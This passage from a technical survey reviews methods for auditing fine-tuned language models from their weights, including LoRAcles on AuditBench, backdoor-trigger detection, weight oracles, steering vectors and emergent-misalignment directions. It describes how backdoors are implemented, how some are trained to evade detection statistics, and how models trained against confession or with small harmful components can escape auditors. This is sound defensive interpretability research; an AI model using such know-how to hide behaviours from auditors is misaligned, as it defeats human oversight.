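A LoRAcle could lower its training loss by learning what web documents are usually about, without using the weights much. The Qwen3-Coder release checks for this on 181 adapters that were not in the training data, by measuring how well the LoRAcle predicts the correct answer when the input vectors come from the right adapter, another adapter, or random numbers.

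| Input vectors | Loss on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

A difference of 0.69 in this loss means the right vectors make each token of the correct answer about twice as probable, on average, as random vectors do. Another adapter's vectors give a higher loss than random ones because they lead the LoRAcle to describe the wrong documents.

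The check can also detect a LoRAcle that ignores its input. In *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3*, ceselder, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. With the usual scaling in step 4, it predicted answers equally well whichever adapter's vectors it received. Doubling the size of the added vectors fixed this, and the loss was then 1.926 with the right adapter and 2.470 with another. When the fixed version described an adapter trained on stone-crushing machinery, it mentioned jaw crushers and granite.

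*LoRAcle* reports that the Qwen3-Coder version reliably recovers topics and facts but can attach a fact to the wrong person or thing, such as giving the correct event with the wrong name. Goel and colleagues' adapters also sometimes made this kind of mistake.

### Hidden behaviours and triggers

AuditBench is a demanding test of whether document training transfers, because nothing in a set of web documents resembles a chat model with a secret loyalty. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that LoRAcles are state of the art on it. They also report that LoRAcles can detect subtle changes in test models, such as those made by subliminal learning, and are the first tool to achieve non-trivial performance at describing semantic backdoor triggers.

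ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, gives detailed scores for a development version from April 2026, built on Qwen3-14B.

| Test | Models | At least one correct answer | Share of all answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 56 | 78.6% | 56.0% |
| Describing a backdoor's trigger | 20 | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| Other unfamiliar fine-tunes | 22 | 45.5% | 27.4% |

These scores are probably too high. ceselder picked this checkpoint because it balanced the three tests well, and five training cycles later the trigger score had dropped from 60% to 35%, or from 12 models to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the test answers and had also graded answers in the checkpoint's last training stage, when the LoRAcle wrote 16 answers to each prompt and reinforcement learning made the higher-graded ones more likely.

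The extra training seems to matter a lot. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* compares LoRAcles trained on different numbers of adapters, after a single pass of ordinary training and no reinforcement learning.

| Training adapters | AuditBench answers correct | Trigger answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4.8% | 15.0% |
| 5,000 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 7,500 | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| 25,000 | 9.8% | 6.2% |

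Even the best of these AuditBench scores is far below 56.0%. It is also below the roughly 15% that Boëlle and colleagues' ordinary introspection adapter achieved with the same base model and a similar measure. Reading documents from weights is evidently a useful start, but most of the ability to name a hidden behaviour seems to come from later training. Those later stages need some way to grade the answers, so the method saves labels mainly in the first stage.

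Training on more adapters improved results on AuditBench, though not with every increase, and didn't help with triggers. The largest run took half as many training steps per adapter as the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report that performance scales smoothly up to 100,000 adapters in models for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, but that the method may need refinement to scale further.

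The trigger results are compatible with Goel and colleagues' failure to recover three-digit codes. A semantic trigger depends on a message's meaning, such as its subject, and the base model may already have a direction for that, whereas an arbitrary code like 432 has no such meaning. LoRAcles also receive the input directions of five matrices per layer, where a learned condition would be most likely to appear.

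De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that LoRAcles are prone to hallucinations and currently elicit only the most salient changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. The second limit is a problem for anyone vetting a model for hidden behaviour. If a developer trained a model on a large amount of customer-service text and a few examples of something harmful, a LoRAcle might describe only the customer service.

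They also report that LoRAcles can describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning. The Qwen3-Coder release was trained only on adapters. For a full update, it keeps only the 16 strongest directions of the change in each matrix, which may omit much of what the fine-tuned model learned if the change is spread over hundreds of directions.

### Reading the update or running it

An introspection adapter works inside the fine-tuned model and, as Boëlle and colleagues point out, has access to all of that model's activations at once. These include the later layers' responses to whatever the update added, but only for the text in the prompt. A LoRAcle doesn't depend on the prompt to activate a behaviour, but it has to infer from a list of directions how the rest of the network would process them.

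Keeping the fine-tuned model out of the process helps when that model has been trained to keep a secret. An introspection adapter has to get a confession from a model trained not to confess, whereas a LoRAcle takes that model's weights only as data. For Boëlle and colleagues' hardest AuditBench group (synthetic documents, then preference training against confession), their figures imply that between 8% and 9% of answers were correct, even with averaging. ceselder's breakdown gives 50.0% for the same group. The two evaluations used different questions and graders, but the gap is large.

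LoRAcle still scored lower when the training against confession used preferences rather than ordinary examples. It scored 50.0% rather than 71.4% on models taught with documents, and 42.9% rather than 57.1% on models taught with example conversations. This may be because the extra training adds strong directions of its own, which push some directions related to the hidden behaviour out of the top 16.

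How a model learned its behaviour matters even more for a simpler method that needs no trained interpreter. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reduces each weight difference to its strongest rank-1 part and examines the resulting model. It succeeded on 85–98% of AuditBench models taught with documents, but on only 18–38% of those taught with conversations, close to its baseline. Because the method succeeds on the document group, a LoRAcle's lower score there is not evidence that the behaviour is missing from the weights.

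Asking a question through an introspection adapter takes about as much compute as asking the fine-tuned model any other question, whereas each question to the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle adds 5,376 positions to the prompt. Training data is easier to prepare for LoRAcles because documents are more plentiful than designed behaviours. Both kinds of interpreter work only for the base model they were built on, and both produce made-up details. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that their method of averaging updates could also provide more training data for LoRAcles.

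### Simulating a small transformer from its weights

A model can also read all the weights of another network instead of an update. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to read transformers with about 2,000 weights. Each transformer has one layer and assigns a four-token input to one of ten classes. The Qwen model receives each row of the transformer's weight matrices as an input vector, labeled with the matrix it comes from.

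In the first half of the study, the oracle had to predict the small network's output for a given input. It learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, with accuracy staying near chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps before jumping to around 92%. But when it had to compute a whole MLP block at once, it stopped improving at 45%. Kabra and colleagues trained a classifier that had no access to the MLP weights, and it scored 45.1%, which showed that the oracle had been predicting the answer from the block's input without using the weight matrices.

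They then had the oracle do one matrix multiplication at a time, running it five times for each run of the small network. Ordinary code did everything else, including the nonlinear steps and the additions to the residual stream. With this setup, accuracy on new networks was 99.0%.

The 99% therefore measures how well the oracle and the code together reproduce a small network's output, not how often the oracle can identify what a network has learned. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code could do the same multiplications exactly, but they wanted to show that a language model can learn to operate on weights at all.

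In the second half of the study, which is closer to interpretation, Kabra and colleagues trained an oracle to answer 17 fixed questions about small networks, such as whether a network has dead neurons or an unusually strong attention pathway. The training networks had harmless defects but no backdoors. The researchers then used the oracle's answers to 13 questions to compute a suspicion score for each of 100 new networks, half of which had backdoors.

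The oracle's AUROC was 0.93 for backdoors with a trigger in the first position. At the threshold that caught 94% of backdoored networks, it also flagged 20% of clean ones. If 1% of networks had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged networks would have one.

The next table gives the AUROC for each kind of backdoor in a mixed test. Kabra and colleagues computed the statistic directly from the attention weights.

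| Backdoor | Attention statistic | Oracle | Oracle trained first as a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.974 |
| The same, trained to evade such statistics | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.806 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.516 | 0.744 | 0.566 |
| First position, but much weaker | 0.445 | 0.774 | 0.496 |

The oracle's advantage is that it always does better than guessing. Training it to simulate first improved its detection of the standard backdoor but worsened its detection of the others, especially the last two, so the ability behind the 99% figure doesn't explain why the oracle is a good general detector. Kabra and colleagues think it learned statistical signs of backdoors rather than how they work. They didn't test whether a small classifier trained on the same networks would do as well.

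It is also unclear whether this would work on a large language model. Giving an interpreter every row of the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, and nobody has shown that compressed weights would keep the relevant signs.

### An untrained model reading raw weights

In a blog post published on 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, could identify from a network's raw weights what it had been trained to do. Most of the networks were small and standalone, so the successes don't show that Astra can read a fine-tuning update to a large model.

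Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, lists the conditions of each experiment. These are the ones that tested reading:

| What Astra had to identify | Weights in each network | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game a network plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 |
| The shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 |
| The language a character-level transformer was trained on | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
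| Which of two Gemma 3 models is sycophantic | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns on chosen texts | 270 million | Python, running the models | 3 of 3 |

Honnibal objects that the post presents different techniques as one ability. Astra worked from the raw numbers alone only on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. With every real language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as a human engineer would. This includes the post's most prominent result, an edit that stopped a small Qwen model from getting stuck in loops. In that case, Astra could also run the model on practice problems.

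In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) credits the MIT group with releasing complete logs of every experiment, but considers the reading tests weak because they used so few cases and the networks contained such strong clues to the answers. In the game test, the prompt labelled each input channel as the player, moving objects, targets or obstacles. Astra could use the position of the player's weights along the bottom row of the grid to infer a paddle and identify the game as Breakout. In the shape test, the last layer's weights correspond to pixels, so they already look somewhat like the picture.

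The language test is harder to dismiss. Astra chose the right language out of three in all six attempts on the three transformers, though its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. It also had to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models. Maier points out that Astra used a method already published by Elhage and colleagues. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra can apply a known analysis to weights, but not that it can understand weights by looking at them.

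A correct answer may also come more from the interpreter's knowledge of common datasets than from the weights. Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* with another general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave Claude every weight as text, but no tools or class names.

Claude correctly identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a very common dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. But it also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks trained on photos of fast food. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

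Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which changes neither what the network has learned nor how accurate it is. Claude still used the signs of the last layer's weights to work out which four outputs belonged together. These were the vehicles, but Claude named the outputs from its memory of the dataset's usual order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

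Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and did not test Astra, so these results don't refute the MIT group's findings. They do show why a correct name is weak evidence unless the interpreter would have given a different name for different weights. The swapped-adapter check on LoRAcles tests this, but the reading tests in the table included no such check.

Of the five tests, the sycophancy test is the closest to interpreting a fine-tune, because it involves a behavioural difference between two versions of a language model. Maier reports that Astra failed all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded only when it could observe attention patterns on texts of its choice, and three correct choices between two models would happen by chance one time in eight.

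## Testing whether an update adds the same concept in every context

Someone who correctly labels an update "sycophancy" still doesn't know how the fine-tuned model will behave. It might flatter everyone, or only people who ask about their own work. Researchers have three main tests for this:

1. Measure how much the update's addition varies from one input to another.
2. Replace the whole update with one fixed vector extracted from it, and see how much of the trained behaviour survives.
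3. Discard the update and train a single vector from scratch on the same data.

They can also add the update to a model's weights or subtract it, and check whether the behaviour changes in opposite ways.

### Measuring how constant the addition is

The constant share is the squared length of the average addition divided by the average squared length of the additions. The toy matrix's additions have lengths 6, 6 and 0 and an average of 4, so its constant share was 16/24, or about 0.67. The remaining third is variation around the average. The additions lie 2, 2 and 4 away from the average, so their average squared distance from it is (4 + 4 + 16)/3 = 8, which is a third of 24.

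A share of 1 means one vector reproduces every addition exactly. A share near 0 means even the best single vector accounts for very little of the additions' total squared length, either because the additions mostly cancel out or because nearly all of that length comes from a few inputs.

Suppose an update adds the vector v on a fraction p of inputs and nothing on the rest. The average is then pv, and the share is p²‖v‖² / (p‖v‖²) = p. The toy matrix is active on two of its three inputs, so its share is two thirds. A backdoor triggered by one message in a thousand would have a share of 0.001 on ordinary messages and 1 on messages that all contain the trigger. The share therefore depends on the texts as well as the update, and a researcher who tests only prompts like the training data could mistake a gated update for a constant one.

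The measure is also sensitive to tokens with unusually large additions, because it squares the lengths. If every addition points in the same direction, but one token in a hundred receives an addition of length 100 and the others receive additions of length 1, the share is only 0.04. Small samples inflate the share. A set of n unrelated random vectors has a share of about 1/n, so 20 tokens with random additions would score around 0.05.

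Published studies more often report cosines. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, added a fixed vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed the resulting shift through the later layers. At each layer, they computed the average cosine between the individual shifts and their mean. One layer after the vector was added, the average was at least 0.8. It then declined, though never below 0.3, and rose again towards the output. So a constant addition at one layer can produce quite variable shifts in later layers. To find out whether the update itself is constant, researchers need to measure its output at the matrix it changes.

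### Replacing an adapter with one vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares adapters for Gemma 3 12B with single vectors. The tasks require the model to infer something not stated in the training data.

| Task | What the training teaches | What the test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Always choosing the risky option, or always the safe one | Whether the model is risky or safe |
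| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a codename, such as "City 12345", to other cities | The city's real name and facts about it |
| Functions | Outputs of a Python function with a random codename | A description of the function in words and code |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Whether the model has a backdoor |

The adapters had rank 64, so each could have written along 64 different directions. Wang and colleagues found that an adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer was enough, and outside the backdoor task it did as well as adapters on every layer, or better. The best layer was 22 for risky or safe behaviour, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for Tokyo. The all-layer adapters almost completely failed the Functions and Locations tests, probably because they overfitted the training data. The vector comparisons therefore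 concern small adapters chosen because they generalised well, and typical adapters that change every layer may behave differently.

To test whether the adapters' outputs varied, the researchers took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They left out the earliest tokens, where the outputs sometimes become very large. For each task except the backdoor, they computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of outputs. The absolute values were almost always close to 1, so the outputs on both texts lay along a single line, even though the adapters had 64 directions available.

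A high absolute cosine between additions doesn't establish that the addition is constant, because the measure ignores sign and length. Additions of 6, 6 and −6 all have absolute cosines of 1 with each other, but their average is 2 and their constant share is 4/36, or 0.11. Wang and colleagues allow for this when they say the adapter has learned to "(conditionally)" add a vector along one direction.

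Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector tests whether the variation in its outputs matters. The researchers extracted the vector's direction in two ways, by averaging the adapter's outputs after scaling each to length 1, and by taking their first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation. They set the vector's strength to the adapter's average strength along that direction. For the function 3x + 2, the vectors produced the unstated generalisation and came close to the adapter's performance in some early layers, but their results were more variable and generally weaker.

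Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the adapters on all the tasks except the backdoor. However, the researchers chose where to add them. For risky or safe behaviour, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and for Locations and Functions, only at the codename. A vector that represents Tokyo therefore has the same direction and strength each time, but the experimenters' code adds it only where "City 12345" appears.

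The trained vectors also may not resemble what the adapter learned. Five training runs on the same function gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. These vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the activation for the real function minus the activation for its codename. A trained vector's success shows that some constant vector is enough to produce the behaviour, but evidence about how the adapter itself produces it has to come from the extracted vectors, which performed less well.

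A vector can also work even if its top tokens don't reveal its concept. With the logit lens, the vector for safe behaviour at layer 22 gave words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "cautious" and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave fragments such as "teger" and "URI", with no apparent connection to Japan. Judging that adapter only by its top tokens would miss a concept that the fine-tuned model can use.

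### How a constant vector can implement a backdoor

In the backdoor task, the model has to make risky choices when the trigger is present and safe choices otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector for this task and always added it at the last token. The model achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples in the training format, even though the vector was the same with or without the trigger.

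Their proposed explanation involves attention. At the last token, an attention layer computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier token. The better the match, the more that token contributes to the result. If s is the added vector and h the activation without it, then, leaving out normalisation, the query becomes

W_Q(h + s) = W_Q h + W_Q s.

The second term is the same in every prompt, but it raises the scores only of tokens whose keys point in a matching direction. Suppose ten earlier tokens, including the trigger, have equal scores, so each gets 10% of the attention. If the added term raises the trigger's score by 5, the trigger's share becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%. In a prompt without the trigger, every token stays at 10%. If the information the trigger contributes favours risk, the model will make risky choices only when the trigger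 is present. This condition comes from the prompt and the base model's attention, so examining the added vector alone may not reveal it.

The evidence for this explanation is preliminary. When the researchers restored the base model's queries at the last token in all layers, the trigger stopped working. This shows that the queries matter, but not that the trigger's contribution favours risk in the way they suggest. Both the vector and the adapter made the model worse than the base model at reporting that it had a backdoor. The cosine comparison left out the backdoor adapters, so it is unclear whether an adapter trained on this task also adds a constant vector.

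Even without a backdoor, a vector added at every token can have most of its effect at one position. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with all other weights frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed over half the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. It promoted the token "To" most, mainly as the first word of the reply. The same vector has less effect later in the reply because how much it changes a token's probability depends on the scores the model already gives to all the tokens.

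When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, they got about three quarters of its accuracy gain. A vector that recovers much of a fine-tune's benefit may encode little more than a good way to start a sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector promoted "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. A set of vectors trained at every layer could match full fine-tuning, but no single-layer vector did as well as that set when the models sampled their answers.

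A fixed vector can also push behaviour the wrong way, as Yu and colleagues' experiment showed. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by measuring how sharply the loss for the intended behaviour curves as the vector changes in each direction. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering along the sharpest directions reversed the intended behaviour 53% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition.

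### Repeating the test on models that describe themselves

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the replacement test on three models that can describe behaviour they learned in fine-tuning. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to make risky choices, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write insecure code, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to play a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word without revealing its aim. The table gives the proportion of answers that counted as self-aware.

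| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter on one matrix always has a single output direction, unlike Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapters. The experiment tests whether the model still describes itself correctly when that direction has a fixed strength.

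For risky choices, a single vector is enough to reproduce the behaviour. For insecure code, the vector extracted from the adapter scored 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the adapter itself and 0.87 for the trained vector. One vector was therefore enough here too, but the extracted vector lost some of the behaviour, although Bozoukov and colleagues say that both kinds of vector capture it fully.

In the game, both vectors scored close to the rank-1 adapter, but that adapter scored below the rank-32 one. For "spring", the rank-32 adapter scored 0.68 and the best vector 0.61. Bozoukov and colleagues attribute the gap between the adapters to the game's greater complexity. This seems plausible, since the model has to plan over several turns instead of making one kind of choice.

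They also tested whether different tasks share a direction for self-awareness by training versions of the same Qwen model on risky choices and insecure code. The directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01 between vectors obtained in the same way. A vector from the risky-choice model produced self-aware answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and vectors from the insecure-code model did even worse on risky choices. So the vectors probably represent something like "risky" or "insecure" rather than self-awareness in general.

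As further evidence, Bozoukov and colleagues report that a vector still works after they remove its overlap with the other task's direction. This is weaker evidence than the failure to transfer between tasks, because when two directions are almost at right angles, there is very little overlap to remove.

### A shared direction for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects, gives a different result. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found it under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. If fine-tunes on medicine, finance and sport all push the model in the same direction, "misaligned" describes their updates better than any of the three topics does.

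In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted such a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, they steered the original model with it, then removed it from that fine-tune and two others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that removing a direction taken from one model also suppressed misalignment in the others.

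*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three public adapters for the same 14-billion-parameter model, trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The adapters scored 0.90 on an index of how far their activation shifts share a direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Misaligned behaviour also transferred, at least between the two domains Nadaf could test. Training on risky financial advice made the model favour misaligned answers to medical questions, and training on bad medical advice had a smaller effect on answers to financial questions.

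One explanation is that the model stores related concepts in overlapping directions. If training adds a vector u, the activation along another feature's direction w changes by w·u, so strengthening one feature also strengthens those whose directions overlap with it. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that narrow training strengthens nearby harmful features in this way.

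A single direction seems to be better at causing misalignment than at removing it. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, report that steering with one averaged activation difference from a narrow fine-tune produced more harmful answers than the fine-tune itself in all six models they tested. When Nadaf removed a small set of shared directions from a fine-tuned model as it generated text, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that, in artificial tasks, one direction could induce misalignment but only partly reverse it. Either the fine-tuned models can produce the same behaviour in other ways, or removing directions during generation is too weak to block the mechanism they share.

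Haseeb and Tahir looked for those routes in attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the same three subjects and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the base model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If the top fives were random, all three would have fewer than 0.001 heads in common on average.

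They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, but they don't account for all of the misalignment, especially in the medical model. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir put one model's outputs for the three heads into another, this restored an average of 59% to 119% of the second model's original effect, depending on the pair. These measurements used only nine prompts. All the example answers used to find the three directions came from the medical model, which may have made the directions look more alike than they are.

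Most of the evidence for convergence comes from adapters for one family of models, Qwen2.5, and full fine-tuning can behave differently. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after adapter training on insecure code, but 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning on the same data. On the main set of test prompts, the adapter moved activations towards the misalignment direction and full fine-tuning moved them away from it. On a second set, both methods moved activations away from that direction, and full fine-tuning moved them further. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, so the difference depends on the data as well as the method.

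The same study transplanted the direction into a model that shared only its original pretraining with the source model. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This is evidence that the concept isn't tied to one fine-tune, though the effect is small.

### Adding and subtracting the update

All these tests work on activations, and a concept prominent there can be a tiny part of the weight update. Nadaf found that the component corresponding to the misalignment directions made up only 0.3% of the weight change's total size, and subtracting it made no useful difference to the misalignment. When Nadaf instead edited the directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, the model formed almost the same directions again in its activations. These edits all relied on one simple way of translating activation directions into weights, so a better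 translation might work.

Task arithmetic avoids the translation by using the whole update. Researchers showed in 2022 that adding an update, or task vector, to a model's weights can give the model an ability, subtracting the update can remove the ability, and adding several updates can combine abilities. If an update encodes a trait and little else, adding it should strengthen the trait, subtracting it should weaken it, and other abilities should stay about the same.

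Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested this with three traits in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They compared activation steering with ordinary task vectors and with contrastive weight steering, which takes the difference between an update that trains a trait and one that trains its opposite. The table gives trait scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B. Starting scores are high in the subtraction rows, presumably because those prompts encouraged the trait.

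| Test | Before | Steering vector | Task vector | Contrastive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "evil" | 0 | 14 | 96 | 91 |
| Add hallucination | 17 | 62 | 95 | 99 |
| Add sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 90 | 87 |
| Subtract "evil" | 95 | 59 | 9 | 2 |
| Subtract hallucination | 98 | 79 | 26 | 3 |
| Subtract sycophancy | 92 | 54 | 32 | 25 |

The weight updates work in both directions, and on Llama they have larger effects than the steering vectors. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the steering vectors added more hallucination and sycophancy than the task vectors did. The steering vectors also came from contrasting prompts rather than from the fine-tunes, so their weaker results on Llama don't show how much of the updates a constant vector would capture.

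The side effects show that the updates contain more than the named trait. Adding the "evil" task vector lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 77% to 60%. Adding the contrastive weights for hallucination lowered it to 36%, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.3%. If those weights encoded only hallucination, adding them might reduce accuracy, but subtracting them should not also destroy the model's ability to do mathematics. Multiple-choice knowledge scores fell only from 68% to between 63% and 64%, so a researcher who ran a single general test could easily miss the damage.

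Perin and colleagues also built rank-1 updates without any fine-tuning. Each has the form scᵀ, where s is the direction of a steering vector. For an input x, the update adds (c·x)s, so its direction is fixed but its strength depends on x. They chose c so that c·x is positive for the average input. On Llama, these updates raised the "evil" score to 63, compared with 14 for the steering vector. On Qwen, both methods scored roughly 90 on sycophancy. The updates also enter the network through the attention output matrices, so the variable strength may not be what made them stronger on Llama. Still, a weak result from one constant vector doesn't rule out an update that uses a single output direction.

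The effect of an update also depends on the weights it is added to. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) describes a robot-control model in which subtracting a task's vector cut success on that task to 0%, while success on tasks used as controls stayed at 100%. Adding the vector to the same model gave 50% success on the task, compared with 95% when it was added to the original base model. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding and subtracting a vector will have equal and opposite effects on a model that has already had further training.

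### Weight disentanglement

It is tempting to take successful task arithmetic as a sign that updates do the same thing everywhere. The usual formal condition for it requires nearly the opposite. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the condition weight disentanglement. Let θ₀ be the base weights, τ₁ and τ₂ the updates for two tasks with no inputs in common, and α₁ and α₂ the strengths at which a researcher adds them. The combined model f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) must then give the same output as

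- f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1,
- f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2,
- f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither.

Each update must therefore leave the model's output unchanged outside its own task. The baking models that mention cakes in unrelated conversations don't meet this condition, but a backdoor that activates only on its trigger could.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues studied image classification with CLIP models, which match images with text. In the largest model, adding the updates for eight tasks raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 85.1%. Subtracting a single update reduced accuracy on its own task to 18.0% on average, while accuracy on a control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.5%. So the updates were fairly specific to their tasks.

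The disentanglement error measures how much two updates interfere when they are combined. It is the proportion of predictions on each task that differ between the combined model and a model with only that task's update, summed over the two tasks. The error was small when both updates were added at low strength and grew when both strengths were above 1. An update can therefore appear specific at its normal strength but interfere with other tasks when a researcher scales it up to make its effect easier to see. Randomly initialised models lacked weight disentanglement, which suggests that pretraining creates this separation between tasks.

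Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, explain how pretraining could do this. For small updates, the condition between two tasks becomes

τ₂ᵀJ(x) = 0 for every input x of task 1,

where J(x) records how the output changes as each weight changes. In words, a small step along task 2's update must not affect the output on task 1. For a single linear layer, this just means ΔW₂x = 0, so task 1's inputs must be at right angles to every input direction of task 2's update. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this approximation, the condition holds if the model uses separate internal features for the two tasks. They also point out that real tasks often share features, and then the guarantee fails.

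Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, found that subtracting a whole toxicity update from a language model also lowered its performance on general knowledge and reasoning. They then used the SVD to find output directions that the update shared with updates for other tasks, and subtracted only the rest of the update. This reduced toxicity by 47% on one benchmark while preserving general performance.

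The formal condition assumes that each task has its own inputs, so it is hard to apply to a trait such as sycophancy. A user can invite flattery in a conversation about medicine, code or poetry, so sycophancy shares its inputs with nearly every other task.

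## Updates that act only in some contexts

Some updates act only in certain contexts because their input directions match only some texts, so they add almost nothing on other texts. An update can also add the same vector everywhere and still change behaviour only in some contexts, because the base model's layers respond to that vector differently on different texts.

### How a constant can have a variable effect

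The simplest parameter to change is a bias, a vector that some parts of a model add regardless of the input. Gröger and colleagues compared bias training, which adjusts a model's existing biases, with their own shift adapter, which adds one new vector to the residual stream at the end of each layer. Only the shift adapter changes a layer's output by the same vector for every input.

Of the 18 models they studied, 13 have no biases at all. The other five, all from the Qwen2.5 family, have them inside attention, where a constant change has different consequences depending on which vector it is added to:

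- **Queries.** A constant added to the query raises the scores of tokens whose keys match it, and those tokens differ from text to text. Wang and colleagues proposed this mechanism for their backdoor.
- **Keys.** A constant added to every key would change all of a query's scores equally, which has no effect. But these models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the changes don't cancel out.
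- **Values.** Attention outputs an average of the values, with weights that sum to 1. A constant added to every value therefore shifts the output by the same vector on any text. That vector then enters the layer's MLP, and the MLP's response depends on the text.

For the last case, suppose activations are single numbers, the MLP outputs max(0, h), and the bias change adds 1 to h. If h was 2, the residual stream gains 1 directly and another 1 from the MLP. If h was −3, the MLP still outputs 0, so the total gain is only 1.

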